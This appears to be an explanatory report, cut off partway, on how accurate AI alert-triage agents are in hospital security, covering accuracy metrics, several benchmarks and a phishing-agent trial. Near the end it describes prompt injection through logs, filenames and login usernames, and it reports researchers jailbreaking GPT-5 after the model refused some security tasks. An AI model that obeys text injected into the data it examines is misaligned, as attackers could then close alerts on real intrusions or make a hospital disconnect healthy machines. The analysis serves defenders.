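# AI in healthcare security: how accurate its outputs are and how to check them before acting

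## What healthcare security teams use AI for, and how a wrong answer can reach a patient

Healthcare security means keeping attackers out of the computers that hospitals and health agencies depend on, and catching insiders who misuse them. A team called the security operations centre (SOC) does much of this work, watching an organisation's systems for attacks and responding to them. The team mostly receives alerts, which are short records from monitoring software that something on a computer, an account or a network looked wrong. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Hospitals have brought AI into the SOC largely because more alerts arrive than people can read carefully.

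An AI can make two kinds of error with alerts. A missed attack (false negative) is a real attack or theft that the system judged harmless or never flagged. A false alarm (false positive) is harmless activity that the system judged malicious. Either error mainly costs money in most businesses, but in a hospital it can delay a patient's treatment, because the computers involved carry drug orders, scans, laboratory results and calls to the doctor on duty.

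### The judgments that teams hand to AI

Alert triage is the first decision on whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it to an analyst. Suppose a computer on a ward connects to a file server it has never contacted before. The AI collects the recent history of the computer and the account using it, compares the pattern with known attacks and returns a verdict. If it judges the alert harmless (a benign verdict), a person may well never look at it. In a June 2026 talk covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Sher Baig, chief executive of the healthcare security company Cyber Salus, named alert overload and slow manual investigation among the reasons hospitals fall behind attackers.

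Security teams also use AI to assess reports of phishing, meaning emails that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Staff forward whatever looks suspicious, including many newsletters and clumsy but genuine messages from suppliers. The AI checks the sender, the links and the wording. If it judges a message malicious, the team may remove it from every inbox in the hospital, so a wrong verdict could cause staff to miss a real drug-recall notice. A wrong benign verdict can be worse than no verdict, because the security team has then told an employee who doubted the link that it is safe.

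Security teams must decide which of the many known weaknesses in medical devices to fix first. Baig said infusion pumps, scanners and patient monitors stay in use for 15 to 20 years on old operating systems. He wanted teams to rank threats by clinical risk, so that they fix flaws in devices critical to care first. Rob Demain, chief executive of the security company e2e-assure, told Infosecurity Magazine that most healthcare organisations lack the data for this kind of prediction, because much of the equipment cannot run monitoring software and large parts of the network are invisible to the team. "No model predicts what it cannot see," he said. His objection applies well beyond devices, because any accuracy score covers only activity that produced data.

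Security teams also use AI to look for staff who snoop in patient charts or steal drugs. Electronic health records log every time someone opens a chart, and monitoring software looks for openings without an evident reason, such as a clerk reading the chart of a neighbour or a celebrity. To detect drug theft, the software compares what a nurse took from the medicine cabinet with what the nurse recorded as given or thrown away, and with the habits of colleagues on the same ward. Both kinds of alert often have innocent explanations. A nurse may open unfamiliar patients' charts while covering on another ward, and a nurse who looks after patients fresh from surgery will withdraw a lot of opioids. A false alarm puts a staff member under suspicion, and a missed theft can mean that a patient got less pain relief than the chart shows.

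Software can also screen help desk requests for access, such as a call from someone who says she is a surgeon, locked out with a patient waiting. Ricardo Amper, chief executive of Incode Technologies, told Fox News that criminals now clone voices and forge convincing messages to get a password reset or a login approved, then move through the hospital's systems as a legitimate user. Incode sells identity checks, so Amper has an interest in the threat looking large, but the mechanism is plausible. The software can err by admitting an impostor, whose later activity looks like an employee's, or by turning away the real surgeon, who then can't get to patient records.

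### Detection software, models that advise, agents that act

Vendors sell all of these products as AI, but they differ considerably in what happens after a wrong answer. Older detection software only raises alerts, using fixed rules (such as twenty failed logins to one account in a minute), lists of known malicious files, or a statistical profile of normal activity. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, can explain the alert and recommend a verdict, and an analyst then decides. An agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps and uses tools such as log searches. With the right permissions, it can also disable an account or disconnect a machine.

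*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy. A level 0 system gives a fixed output for a fixed input. Level 1 follows explicit instructions, and level 2 calls tools according to preset logic. A level 3 system plans, acts and revises its plan with little oversight, and a level 4 system also keeps learning as it works. The survey rates the security risk as minimal at level 0 and very high at level 4, because behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit as autonomy increases. This reasoning is fair but incomplete. A hospital should not be much reassured by a minimal rating, because a level 0 filter that passes a ransomware file will pass that file every time.

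Classical monitoring checks a defined stream of data against fixed thresholds. According to Lazer and colleagues, an agent keeps track of earlier events, widens the search to related users and machines, and fetches more logs when a first detection seems worth investigating. They list Microsoft Security Copilot and Exabeam Copilot among the products that already support phishing triage and incident response. They also cite Oesch and co-workers, who argue that each agent should handle one narrow stage of the defence instead of all of it. That would separate the agent that judges an alert from the agent that acts on it, although this helps little if the second agent simply accepts the first one's verdict.

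### One alert on a medication-dispensing server

Nurses on a ward take drugs from dispensing cabinets, which have locked drawers. The nurse selects a patient on the screen, the cabinet lists the orders a pharmacist has approved, and the right drawer opens. A central server sends those orders to the cabinets and logs who took what. The following case is invented, but its steps are ordinary.

At 2:10 a.m., monitoring software on the server records that a maintenance account has started a script that opened a connection to a computer outside the hospital. A fixed rule sends the SOC an alert for that combination, regardless of why the script ran.

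An agent investigates the alert. It finds that the account belongs to the manufacturer of the cabinets, that the login came through the manufacturer's usual remote-access route, and that the outside address is on no list of known malicious addresses. It finds no maintenance ticket for that night. This evidence fits either a technician who worked at night and forgot to file a ticket or an intruder who stole the manufacturer's account. The agent still returns a verdict, with a confidence figure and a paragraph of reasons that would read smoothly whichever verdict it gave.

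The next step is containment, an action that limits an attack, such as isolating a device or disabling an account. If the verdict is malicious and the agent has permission, it isolates the server. New orders then stop reaching the cabinets, and staff have to dispense by hand for some hours. An intruder would lose access to the server, but if the activity was a technician's, the hospital gains nothing from the disruption. Depending on the product, the cabinets may run for a while on the orders they already hold, but those do not include the patient who arrived at half past two or the dose that a doctor has just changed. The nurse has to override the cabinet, without the usual pharmacist's check, or call the pharmacy and wait.

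If the AI instead calls the alert benign when an intruder controls the account, the cabinets keep working overnight while the intruder reaches other servers. By morning the hospital may have to shut down its whole network, including the dispensing server. Either error can leave a nurse at a cabinet without the order she needs, but after the false alarm only one system is down, and a technician can reconnect it as soon as somebody notices the mistake. Disabling the account or blocking the outside address would have been less disruptive, because either would have cut off this connection and left the cabinets running. The confidence required before the AI acts depends on how much harm each error would do, and so on which action it takes.

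### What an attack costs once it has spread

Two attacks on American state hospitals in 2026 show how a missed attack can affect patients. In one, on 19 February, ransomware, which locks an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment, struck the University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC). UMMC runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, equipped to treat the most serious injuries. *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that UMMC closed all 35 of its clinics and cancelled elective procedures, though *UMMC reopens clinics following ransomware attack* (Hughes, 2026) says one dialysis clinic stayed open. Emergency rooms kept working, using paper records. Richard Bell, a 55-year-old with a form of lymphoma, drove three hours for blood tests and chemotherapy and got neither, according to *Mississippi hospital system closes all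 clinics after ransomware attack* (Associated Press, 2026). *UMMC extends clinic closures after cyberattack, launches triage line* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that UMMC set up a telephone line for urgent needs such as medication refills and visits after surgery. The clinics reopened on 2 March.

Much of the disruption came from the hospital's own decision to shut down its network and the systems connected to it. In University of Mississippi Medical Center's *#UMMCStrong, Always* (2026), the vice chancellor wrote to staff that the shutdown was critical to contain the damage. She may well have been right, and by that stage every option would have left some patients without care.

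The University of New Mexico's health system had a similar but shorter disruption in October. Administrators told staff that the breach was detected at about 11:30 a.m. on Monday 26 October, and about 40 minutes after the detection they told staff to shut down and unplug their computers, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). Greig (2026) reported in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* that ambulances went to other hospitals in Albuquerque and Santa Fe for about two hours. The hospital has the only Level 1 trauma centre in New Mexico. During the diversion, the state had no emergency department able to treat the worst injuries, the Associated Press noted in *A cybersecurity issue forces a major New Mexico hospital to divert patients* (2026), and the health system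 cancelled the day's appointments at more than 30 clinics.

By Wednesday all the New Mexico hospital's facilities were working again and it had paid no ransom, according to Greig's follow-up, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (2026). The attackers, a new group called BYOD, claimed 36,000 machines. Officials said the attack had hit only end-user devices and no core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). If the officials are right, that would help explain why the New Mexico hospital lost two days and the Mississippi hospital, whose records system went offline, lost eleven. This is only a likely explanation, because the comparison covers just two hospitals and different groups attacked them.

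Nobody has shown that an AI, or any other tool, missed an alert in either case. A UMMC spokesperson said in a statement carried by News From The States that its monitoring systems had "worked as designed" and that no single user error had let the attackers in. The hospital was assessing itself and had not finished its investigation, but no public evidence contradicts its account. New Mexico, citing the police investigation, has said little. The two attacks show the harm an intrusion can do when it gets far enough, however it got through.

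Disconnection can also last for weeks. University Hospitals in Cleveland detected unusual activity on its servers on 22 October 2026 and cut its systems off from the internet as a precaution. More than two weeks later, its hospitals, emergency departments and doctors' offices were open, but patients still could not renew prescriptions or read test results online, according to News 5 Cleveland's *UH patients face longer phone waits as cyber incident disruption continues*.

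A cyberattack can disrupt parts of a hospital that few people would expect. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (2026), a systematic review, gathered case studies and staff posts on social media from several countries. At Dax General Hospital in France, ransomware disabled the sterilisation service's records, so nobody could confirm that instruments were safe, and the hospital cancelled operations. Elsewhere, staff described laboratory fridge failures that made blood products inaccessible, pagers and door locks that stopped working when a patient needed life-saving care, and patients they could not find because the bed-monitoring system was down. Posts like these show that such failures happen, but not how often they happen or how many people they harm.

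### When the security software is the cause

A mistaken defence can also reach patients, as happened in a large incident that did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows machines running Falcon, its program that companies and hospitals install to watch for attacks. A programming error in the update, not an attack, made the machines crash.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed count of affected hospitals in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing services every few hours for signs of ransomware, so they had a record of the weeks before and after. Of 2,232 US hospitals with usable data, 759 (34.0%) had disruptions that the scans could detect. The team examined 1,098 disrupted services individually and classed 239 as patient-facing,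 including fetal monitoring, access to medical images and staff access to patient records. Another 169 served hospital operations, such as shift schedules. More than half were irrelevant to care or could not be identified. Most of the hospital services came back within six hours, but 7.8% stayed down for more than 48 hours.

Some hospital services are always down, so part of the count could be coincidence. For one type of connection, which record systems use to exchange data, the researchers found an average of 6.0 outages a day in the two weeks before, 128 on the day itself, and 10.5 a day afterwards, so coincidence can explain little of that day's total. The study has more serious limits. Its sample consisted of organisations that use the records system Epic, so 34% is not a share of all American hospitals. Services behind firewalls or in the cloud are harder to scan, so the study may have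 missed some disruptions. Staff at some hospitals may also have had a way round an outage that looked total from outside. The scans did not measure whether any patients were harmed.

The outage does show that software with enough control over a computer to protect it can also stop it, and an agent with permission to isolate machines has the same kind of control. A single mistaken isolation is far less serious than the 2024 outage, because an analyst can normally lift it from a central console, whereas repairing the crashed computers required direct manual access to each one. The outage is a closer parallel when an agent repeats a mistake across many machines. If an agent misjudges one dispensing server because of the manufacturer's maintenance script, it may well misjudge every server on which the manufacturer runs that script, all on the same night.

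### Why one accuracy figure says little

In a made-up example, a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 50 of which come from real attacks. The base rate, the share of all alerts that come from real attacks, is 0.5%. An AI checks every alert, catching 45 of the real attacks and raising 199 false alarms.

| AI's verdict | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Benign | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
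| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 9,796 (45 plus 9,751) of 10,000, or 98.0%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system catches, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of the system's alarms that are real attacks, here 45 of 244, or 18.4%.

A rule that dismisses every alert would be right 9,950 times in 10,000, an accuracy of 99.5%, but it would catch no attacks. It would still score higher than the AI in the table, because accuracy counts every error equally and nearly all the alerts are harmless. A system that missed all 50 attacks and raised 154 false alarms would make 204 errors, the same number as the AI in the table, which missed 5 attacks and raised 199 false alarms. Both would have an accuracy of 98.0%, so a buyer with only that number could not tell them apart.

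Precision has a trap of its own, because it moves with the base rate even when the software stays the same. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the share of harmless alerts that set off a false alarm (199 of 9,950, or 2%) and *b* for the base rate. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Keeping *r* at 90% and *f* at 2%, and changing only the mix of alerts, gives this:

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision |
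|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.0% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 97.6% | 70.3% |
| 0.5% | 98.0% | 18.4% |

A vendor that tests its product on data in which half the cases are attacks can truthfully advertise a precision of 97.8%. In the example SOC, four out of five of the same product's alarms would be false, even though its accuracy would be slightly higher than in the vendor's test.

Whether 18.4% precision is bad depends on what each alarm triggers. If an analyst reviews each alarm, the team reads 244 alerts instead of 10,000 and still finds 45 of the 50 attacks, which many SOCs would gladly accept. If each alarm isolates a machine, 199 machines are isolated by mistake, and some of them may be dispensing servers.

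These calculations also assume that someone knows the ground truth, the correct answer against which an output is scored. Analysts can usually work it out for the 244 alarms, because they investigate those anyway. The five missed attacks are among the 9,756 alerts the AI judged benign, about one in every 1,950, and analysts have no reason to open any particular one. The table doesn't include intrusions that triggered no alert. A hospital can therefore measure its system's precision during ordinary work, but it learns about recall only by rechecking alerts the AI dismissed, or when a missed attack comes to light.

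## Benchmark tests of AI agents that investigate security alerts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. It can show how many attacks an AI dismisses, which a hospital struggles to learn from ordinary work. Researchers stage or record an attack, note which log entries the attacker caused, and give the AI the resulting alerts without the answers. They can then count missed attacks as easily as false alarms. However, the researchers also choose the network, the attacker and the proportion of attacks, and each choice affects the score.

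### Five ways of organising the same model

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark built from a published recording of a company network during a four-day attack. The researchers replayed the logs through Wazuh, a program of the kind SOCs use to collect and search logs, and its detection rules raised alerts much as they would on a live network. Each system under test received only one alert and had to search for more information. It could fetch other alerts by rule, machine and time, look up records of an internet address or a user, count alerts, or look for unusual spikes. It then had to dismiss or escalate the alert. The sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack.

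The team compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. All five used the same tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts dismissed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates and decides, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
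| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each one after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates and decides, then writes and answers checking questions before a final verdict | 158 (70.2%) |

(The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other totals in the paper.)

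Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, missed the fewest attacks and cost the least. It used about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language model providers charge for) per alert, while Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and missed far more attacks. In this test, using extra computation for repeated investigations or self-review did not improve triage.

Direct-Prompt's published scores imply that it raised only one false alarm among the 1,022 harmless alerts. Its accuracy therefore works out at 92.6%, even though it dismissed two in five attack alerts. So few false alarms also suggest that the agent dismissed alerts much too readily, since it could have escalated dozens more without burdening anyone.

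Most of the missed alerts could have been caught. At least one of the five approaches escalated 199 of the 225, but all five agreed on only 32. Tsegai and colleagues conclude that much of the loss depends on how the investigation is organised. That is probably right, although each approach ran only once on each alert, so some of the disagreement may be chance.

### When a search finds nothing

The researchers reviewed the transcripts of every investigation for behaviors that preceded a wrong dismissal. The clearest one involved searches that returned no results.

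Suppose a web server rejects a request for a page that does not exist, which triggers an alert. The agent looks for other activity from the same sender but searches the wrong hour, or enters the address in the wrong field, and gets no records. It concludes that the request was an isolated mistake and closes the alert, although the result shows only that one search found nothing. Evidence of scanning may have been in the alert from the start, such as the name of a scanning tool in the request.

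ReAct dismissed 69 of 70 attack alerts (98.6%) when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 47 of 155 (30.3%) when at least one did. Direct-Prompt showed a similar but smaller gap, at 80.0% and 27.6%. Across all five approaches, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals, or about a third, came after investigations that retrieved no records. In the rest, the agent had retrieved at least one record and still dismissed the attack.

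In this sample, empty searches gave almost no information about whether an alert came from the attack. The five approaches dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding nothing, and 18.4% of those came from the attack, compared with 18.0% of all alerts in the sample. The agents treated an empty result as reassuring even though it turned up about as often for attacks as for harmless activity. An empty result can be useful evidence when the search is thorough, for example if it shows that a suspicious program ran on no other machine.

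These figures show an association, and alerts that leave few traces could be harder to judge for other reasons. But a comparison of two of the approaches suggests that the searching itself matters. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they made similar decisions, escalating 85 and 79. ReAct did worse overall partly because it more often found no records. Searching again did not solve this problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches was empty, but only 11.9% after two empty searches, as if each one had counted as evidence for dismissing the alert.

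The transcripts also showed that every approach except Direct-Prompt gathered less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. ReAct made an average of 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. For Chain-of-Verification, the averages were 1.68 and 2.55. The difference arises partly because agents usually dismissed an alert when their searches found nothing, and harmless events may simply leave fewer related records. Even so, none of the five designs required a fuller search before a dismissal. This is a design fault, because an analyst will look again at an escalated alert, but a dismissal may be the last decision anyone makes about it.

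In the dispensing-server example, the agent did not find the outside address on any list of malicious addresses, which suggested that the connection was harmless. It also found no maintenance ticket, but that suggested an intruder. An agent that treats every empty search as reassuring would wrongly take the missing ticket as a sign of safety.

### A sample made up almost entirely of web scans

Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from directory enumeration, in which an attacker's program requests a long list of likely web addresses to find hidden pages. Another 94 came from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Attackers do both before they break in. Three more alerts came from scans for other services. Only two came from the intruder gaining administrator rights, which is the event a SOC most needs to catch.

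An analyst may therefore still discover an attack when the agent misses some of its alerts. All 225 alerts belonged to one campaign, and Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 directory alerts, any one of which might have led an analyst to the attacker. The 40.4% figure probably overstates the danger for a noisy scan. However, the benchmark offers hardly any evidence about a quiet intruder who sets off one or two alerts in a week, which is the greater worry for a hospital.

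Two detection rules, both triggered by web-server errors, produced 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones. A SOC that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, a better result than any AI system in the paper achieved on the full sample. This approach would fail on a real network, where broken links and mistyped addresses cause such errors all day. That also weakens the case against the agents, because dismissing an isolated web error is often sensible on an ordinary network, and the sample contained no harmless web errors to test whether an agent could tell them from attacks.

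The sample also had a far higher proportion of attacks than occurs in practice. Of the 1,112 alerts that Direct-Prompt dismissed, 91 were attacks, or one in 12. If only 0.5% of alerts were attacks, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, about one dismissed alert in 500 would be an attack, and an analyst rechecking dismissed alerts at random would need far longer to find one.

### Why GPT-5 scored 98% on a different test

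*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reported much better triage results from a benchmark called SIABench. The team, from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, drew 135 alerts from two public collections of network traffic. Each came with a packet capture, a recording of the data that crossed the network, cut to about 10,000 packets. The agent had to say whether the alert was genuine.

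| Model | Collection 1: attacks caught | Collection 1: harmless alerts cleared | Collection 2: attacks caught | Collection 2: harmless alerts cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

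GPT-5 was 98% accurate on the first collection and 97.1% accurate on the second. In ALERT-BENCH, the best of the five approaches caught 59.6% of the attack alerts.

Small samples explain little of that gap, although they make the second collection nearly useless for measuring recall. All four models caught four of its five attacks, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 38% to 96%. Their accuracies on that collection ranged from 51.4% to 97.1% only because their false alarms differed. The first collection gives a narrower range, since catching 48 of 50 attacks implies a recall of roughly 87% to 99% on attacks of that sort, well above what any of the five approaches achieved.

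Giving the agent the evidence probably made a large difference. A SIABench agent still had to run tools to read the capture, but the researchers had already chosen where it should look. GPT-4o-mini is smaller and generally weaker than GPT-4.1, yet it caught 47 of the 55 attacks in the two collections. Some of that came from a tendency to call alerts genuine, since it also did so for 34 of the 80 harmless ones. The attacks also differed, and included floods of traffic, password guessing and botnet activity, much of which is conspicuous in a packet capture.

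*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how the available evidence affects an agent's answers. Its agents received a question about an attack and a database of 57 log tables, with no guide to what the tables contained. In one experiment, the researchers varied which tables GPT-4o could search. Its average score was 0.260 with all the tables, 0.459 with only the security alerts and no raw logs, and 0.213 with the alerts removed. The agent did better with less material to search, as long as the alerts remained. The alerts-only condition had some advantage, though, because the researchers had built the questions from the alert tables.

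Results also depend on how new the model is. When Wu and colleagues gave different models the same search task, GPT-4.1 scored 0.338, GPT-5.1 scored 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 0.606. GPT-4.1 was a year and a half old when the ALERT-BENCH study appeared, so its 40% miss rate there doesn't show the limit of what current models can do.

GPT-4.1 did better on a 300-alert subset of ALERT-BENCH, where Tsegai and colleagues ran it as a single agent taken from their own multi-agent design. They instructed the agent that failing to find related events does not show that an alert is harmless, and that a wrong dismissal is worse than a wrong escalation. It caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, and about nine in ten of the alerts it flagged as attacks were attacks. The researchers had tuned the design on 170 other alerts from the same recording and describe no similar tuning for the five approaches,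 so the comparison favours their agent. Still, changing an agent's instructions may well improve its results as much as changing its model.

Some models remain inadequate even with better instructions. When the researchers ran their complete design with other models on the same subset, the small Llama 3.1 8B caught 5 of the 54 attack alerts. Gemma4 31B caught all 54, but more than a third of its alarms were false. The more recent Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 and is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

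No model has been tested on both ALERT-BENCH and SIABench's triage test, so it is unclear how much of the gap between their results comes from the evidence, the model or the instructions. The more useful test for a hospital is the one that more closely resembles how its own product works. If the product receives an alert and must find the relevant logs itself, the SIABench score is the wrong one to rely on.

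GPT-5 refused some of the security tasks as violations of its usage policy, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its restrictions. A hospital using the model without a jailbreak might encounter refusals that the 98% result does not account for.

### Which step of an investigation goes wrong

An agent investigating an alert has to choose what to look for, write a working search, interpret the results and connect the findings. The benchmarks test different combinations of these skills, so a high score on one may not predict performance on another.

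*CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests only how well a model understands material it is given. Some multiple-choice questions ask about a suspicious file's behaviour, based on a report from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer on which analysts let the file run and record what it does. Others ask about published reports on attackers. Under the stricter of two scoring methods, the model must select all the correct options and no others (*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, 2025). The reading is demanding, since a malware question can run to 128,000 tokens. But the model never has to find evidence itself, so a top score would not rule out the failures seen in ALERT-BENCH.

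Writing database queries that work seems to be an obstacle for the models. In ExCyTIn-Bench, models whose queries succeeded more often also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.86. This does not prove that query writing is what limits the scores, because a model that writes good queries is probably better at everything else too. Scores rose steeply as the researchers raised the step limit from 5 to 15, then levelled off.

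ExCyTIn-Bench gives an agent 1 point for a correct answer and partial credit for some wrong ones. A wrong answer gets 0.4 if it contains the finding one step short of the solution and 0.16 if it contains a finding two steps short, with these partial marks added together. Claude Opus 4.5's average of 0.606 therefore does not mean that it solved 60.6% of the questions. Every question also assumes that an attack took place, so the benchmark measures how well an agent reconstructs a known attack, but not whether it would have dismissed the first alert.

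Choosing what to look for may be the weakest step in an agent's investigation. The best evidence comes from *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), which compared three set-ups on alerts from working corporate systems. A single model that saw only the alert had a false-positive rate of 29.8%. Giving it search tools lowered the rate to 24.9%, though it used them only 1.3 times per alert on average. The CORTEX system, a team of agents that each follow a prepared checklist for one type of alert, had a rate of 14.2%. The checklist for logins from two distant cities, for example, includes fetching the account's recent logins and working out whether anyone could have made the journey in time. Specifying what to fetch seems to have helped more than providing search tools alone.

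CORTEX's results may have other explanations. Extra computation may have helped, since CORTEX took about two and a half minutes per alert, against 45 seconds for the single agent with tools, and used more than five times as many tokens. Its checklists also include rules for when an alert deserves action, such as when a new account has administrator rights. If the analysts who labelled the alerts followed similar rules, CORTEX had an advantage in matching their labels.

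There is reason for caution about the figures. Four of the seven authors work for the company Fluency Security. The authors say they computed the false-positive rate on alerts that the system judged to need no action. A wrong verdict on one of those alerts would ordinarily be a missed attack, so it is unclear which error they counted. They name recall as a measure but report no figure for it, so a hospital could not tell from the paper how many attacks CORTEX would miss.

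Even strong models had trouble connecting findings in the other half of SIABench. Jajodia and colleagues took 25 exercises, with 229 questions in all, from sites that train security analysts. One type of task was to use a copy of a computer's memory to work out how an intruder got in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of about 82% of the questions per exercise, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 exercises. GPT-5, which was nearly perfect at triage, got every question right in 5. Both models failed most often because some questions depended on the answers to others. For instance, if an agent could not extract a malicious file from the network traffic, it could not answer any questions about what the file did.

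Solutions to these exercises are public, so the models' training data may include some of them. GPT-5 still answered 17 of 20 questions on four newer exercises published after its training data ended, which suggests that memorisation does not explain its performance.

The way models fail has changed between generations. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions and answered 19.2% wrongly. GPT-5 gave up on 0.4% and answered 14.9% wrongly, and most of its other failures came from running out of attempts. GPT-5 made fewer errors overall, but when it failed it usually still gave an answer. This matters because an analyst can see when an agent has given up, but can't tell a wrong answer from a right one without checking it.

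Benchmarks have begun to cover models released in 2026 and the work that follows a break-in. *SecRespond* (2026) tests models on that work, including Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that reconstructs a known intrusion well could still have closed the alert that should have revealed it, so such tests cannot replace a triage test.

### No known hospital data

None of these datasets is known to come from a hospital. ALERT-BENCH replays an attack on a recorded company network, and the SIABench triage alerts come from research collections of network traffic. The ExCyTIn-Bench logs come from Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses for demonstrations. CORTEX used data from real security teams, with the names disguised. Its alerts on Microsoft 365 logins, shared files and new user accounts are probably the closest to what a hospital SOC sees, since hospitals use the same office software.

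Normal activity is different in a hospital. Nurses share computers, staff log in at all hours, and manufacturers connect remotely to machines that only they may modify. The benchmarks' published descriptions mention no infusion pumps, dispensing cabinets or logs of who opened which chart, so the scores don't measure how well agents detect drug theft or snooping in records. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts remain ambiguous until someone checks the purpose of a machine, the role of an account or the list of approved maintenance. Their agents had no access to this information. An agent might do better than its benchmark results in a hospital that connects it to maintenance records, or worse if technicians there rarely file tickets.

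### Instructions hidden in logs and emails

A language model receives its instructions and the material it examines as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into the material, a technique called prompt injection. Security data gives attackers many chances to do this because they write much of it themselves. They choose the wording of a phishing email, the name of a malicious file and the text their software sends to identify itself to a web server. They can even get a sentence into the logs by entering it as the username in a failed login.

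The attacker might use the hidden text to claim that the activity is part of an approved test and that the alert should be closed, or to send the agent to search somewhere irrelevant. If the agent can take containment actions, the attacker might falsely implicate a healthy machine so that the hospital's own defence disconnects it. The attacker does not need access to the AI, because the agent fetches the text during a normal investigation. Searching more widely helps against ordinary attackers, but it also brings in more text that an attacker could have written.

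These benchmarks do not measure how often prompt injection works against alert-triage agents. Wei and colleagues list it among the weaknesses of CORTEX but report no test of it. Tsegai and colleagues warn that evidence influenced by an attacker may lead their system to wrong decisions, but they also give no figure. The jailbreak that Jajodia and colleagues used on GPT-5 shows that wording alone can override a model's restrictions. However, they placed it in the instructions, which a model is supposed to follow, and a sentence in a log might have less effect.

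The recording behind ALERT-BENCH dates from 2022 or earlier, before SOCs used language-model agents. Its miss rates therefore come from an attacker who was not trying to fool an AI. An attacker who knows that a hospital uses an agent to close alerts can try to fool it by adding a few words addressed to the agent to a filename.

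## Trials of security analysts working with AI verdicts

The benchmarks scored agents working alone. When an analyst reviews an agent's verdicts, the relevant measure is how many attacks the two catch together. Review could make a mediocre agent reasonably safe if the analyst notices its mistakes, but it only adds delay if the analyst accepts every verdict.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign analysts by chance to work with or without the AI, so any difference in results probably comes from the AI and not from who chose to use it. To learn whether analysts catch the AI's errors, the researchers must also make sure that it is sometimes wrong. Only one published trial with working security analysts seems to have done both, and the company that sells the AI ran it.

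### How Microsoft tested its phishing agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that reviews emails employees have reported as suspicious. The agent labels each email malicious or harmless and writes a short reason. In normal use, it closes the emails it labels harmless, and analysts see only the rest.

In the trial, 167 analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 real emails. They could open screenshots of each email and the page it linked to, along with the raw text and attachments made safe to handle. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy combined, and they earned four times as many points for correctly identifying a malicious email as for correctly identifying a harmless one.

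Researchers randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order with no AI output. The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged placed first. The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but did not know that an AI had arranged them.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which experts judged malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes for the analysts to catch. To create a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached the reason the agent had given for a similar genuine email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the reason given for a real one. Bono created false alarms in much the same way.

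Each analyst's 25 emails included two planted agent errors, a missed attack and a false alarm. The agent was right about the other 23, four of which were malicious. It caught four of the five attacks in each queue, a recall of 80%, and four of its five alarms were real. Bono writes that these rates are close to what Microsoft has measured for the agent on large random samples.

### Headline gains that assume a perfect agent

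In Bono's best-known result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are, rose by 77%. Bono calculated both figures without the planted errors, assuming that the agent is always right, as it had been on the original 93 emails, and that nobody reads the emails it judged harmless.

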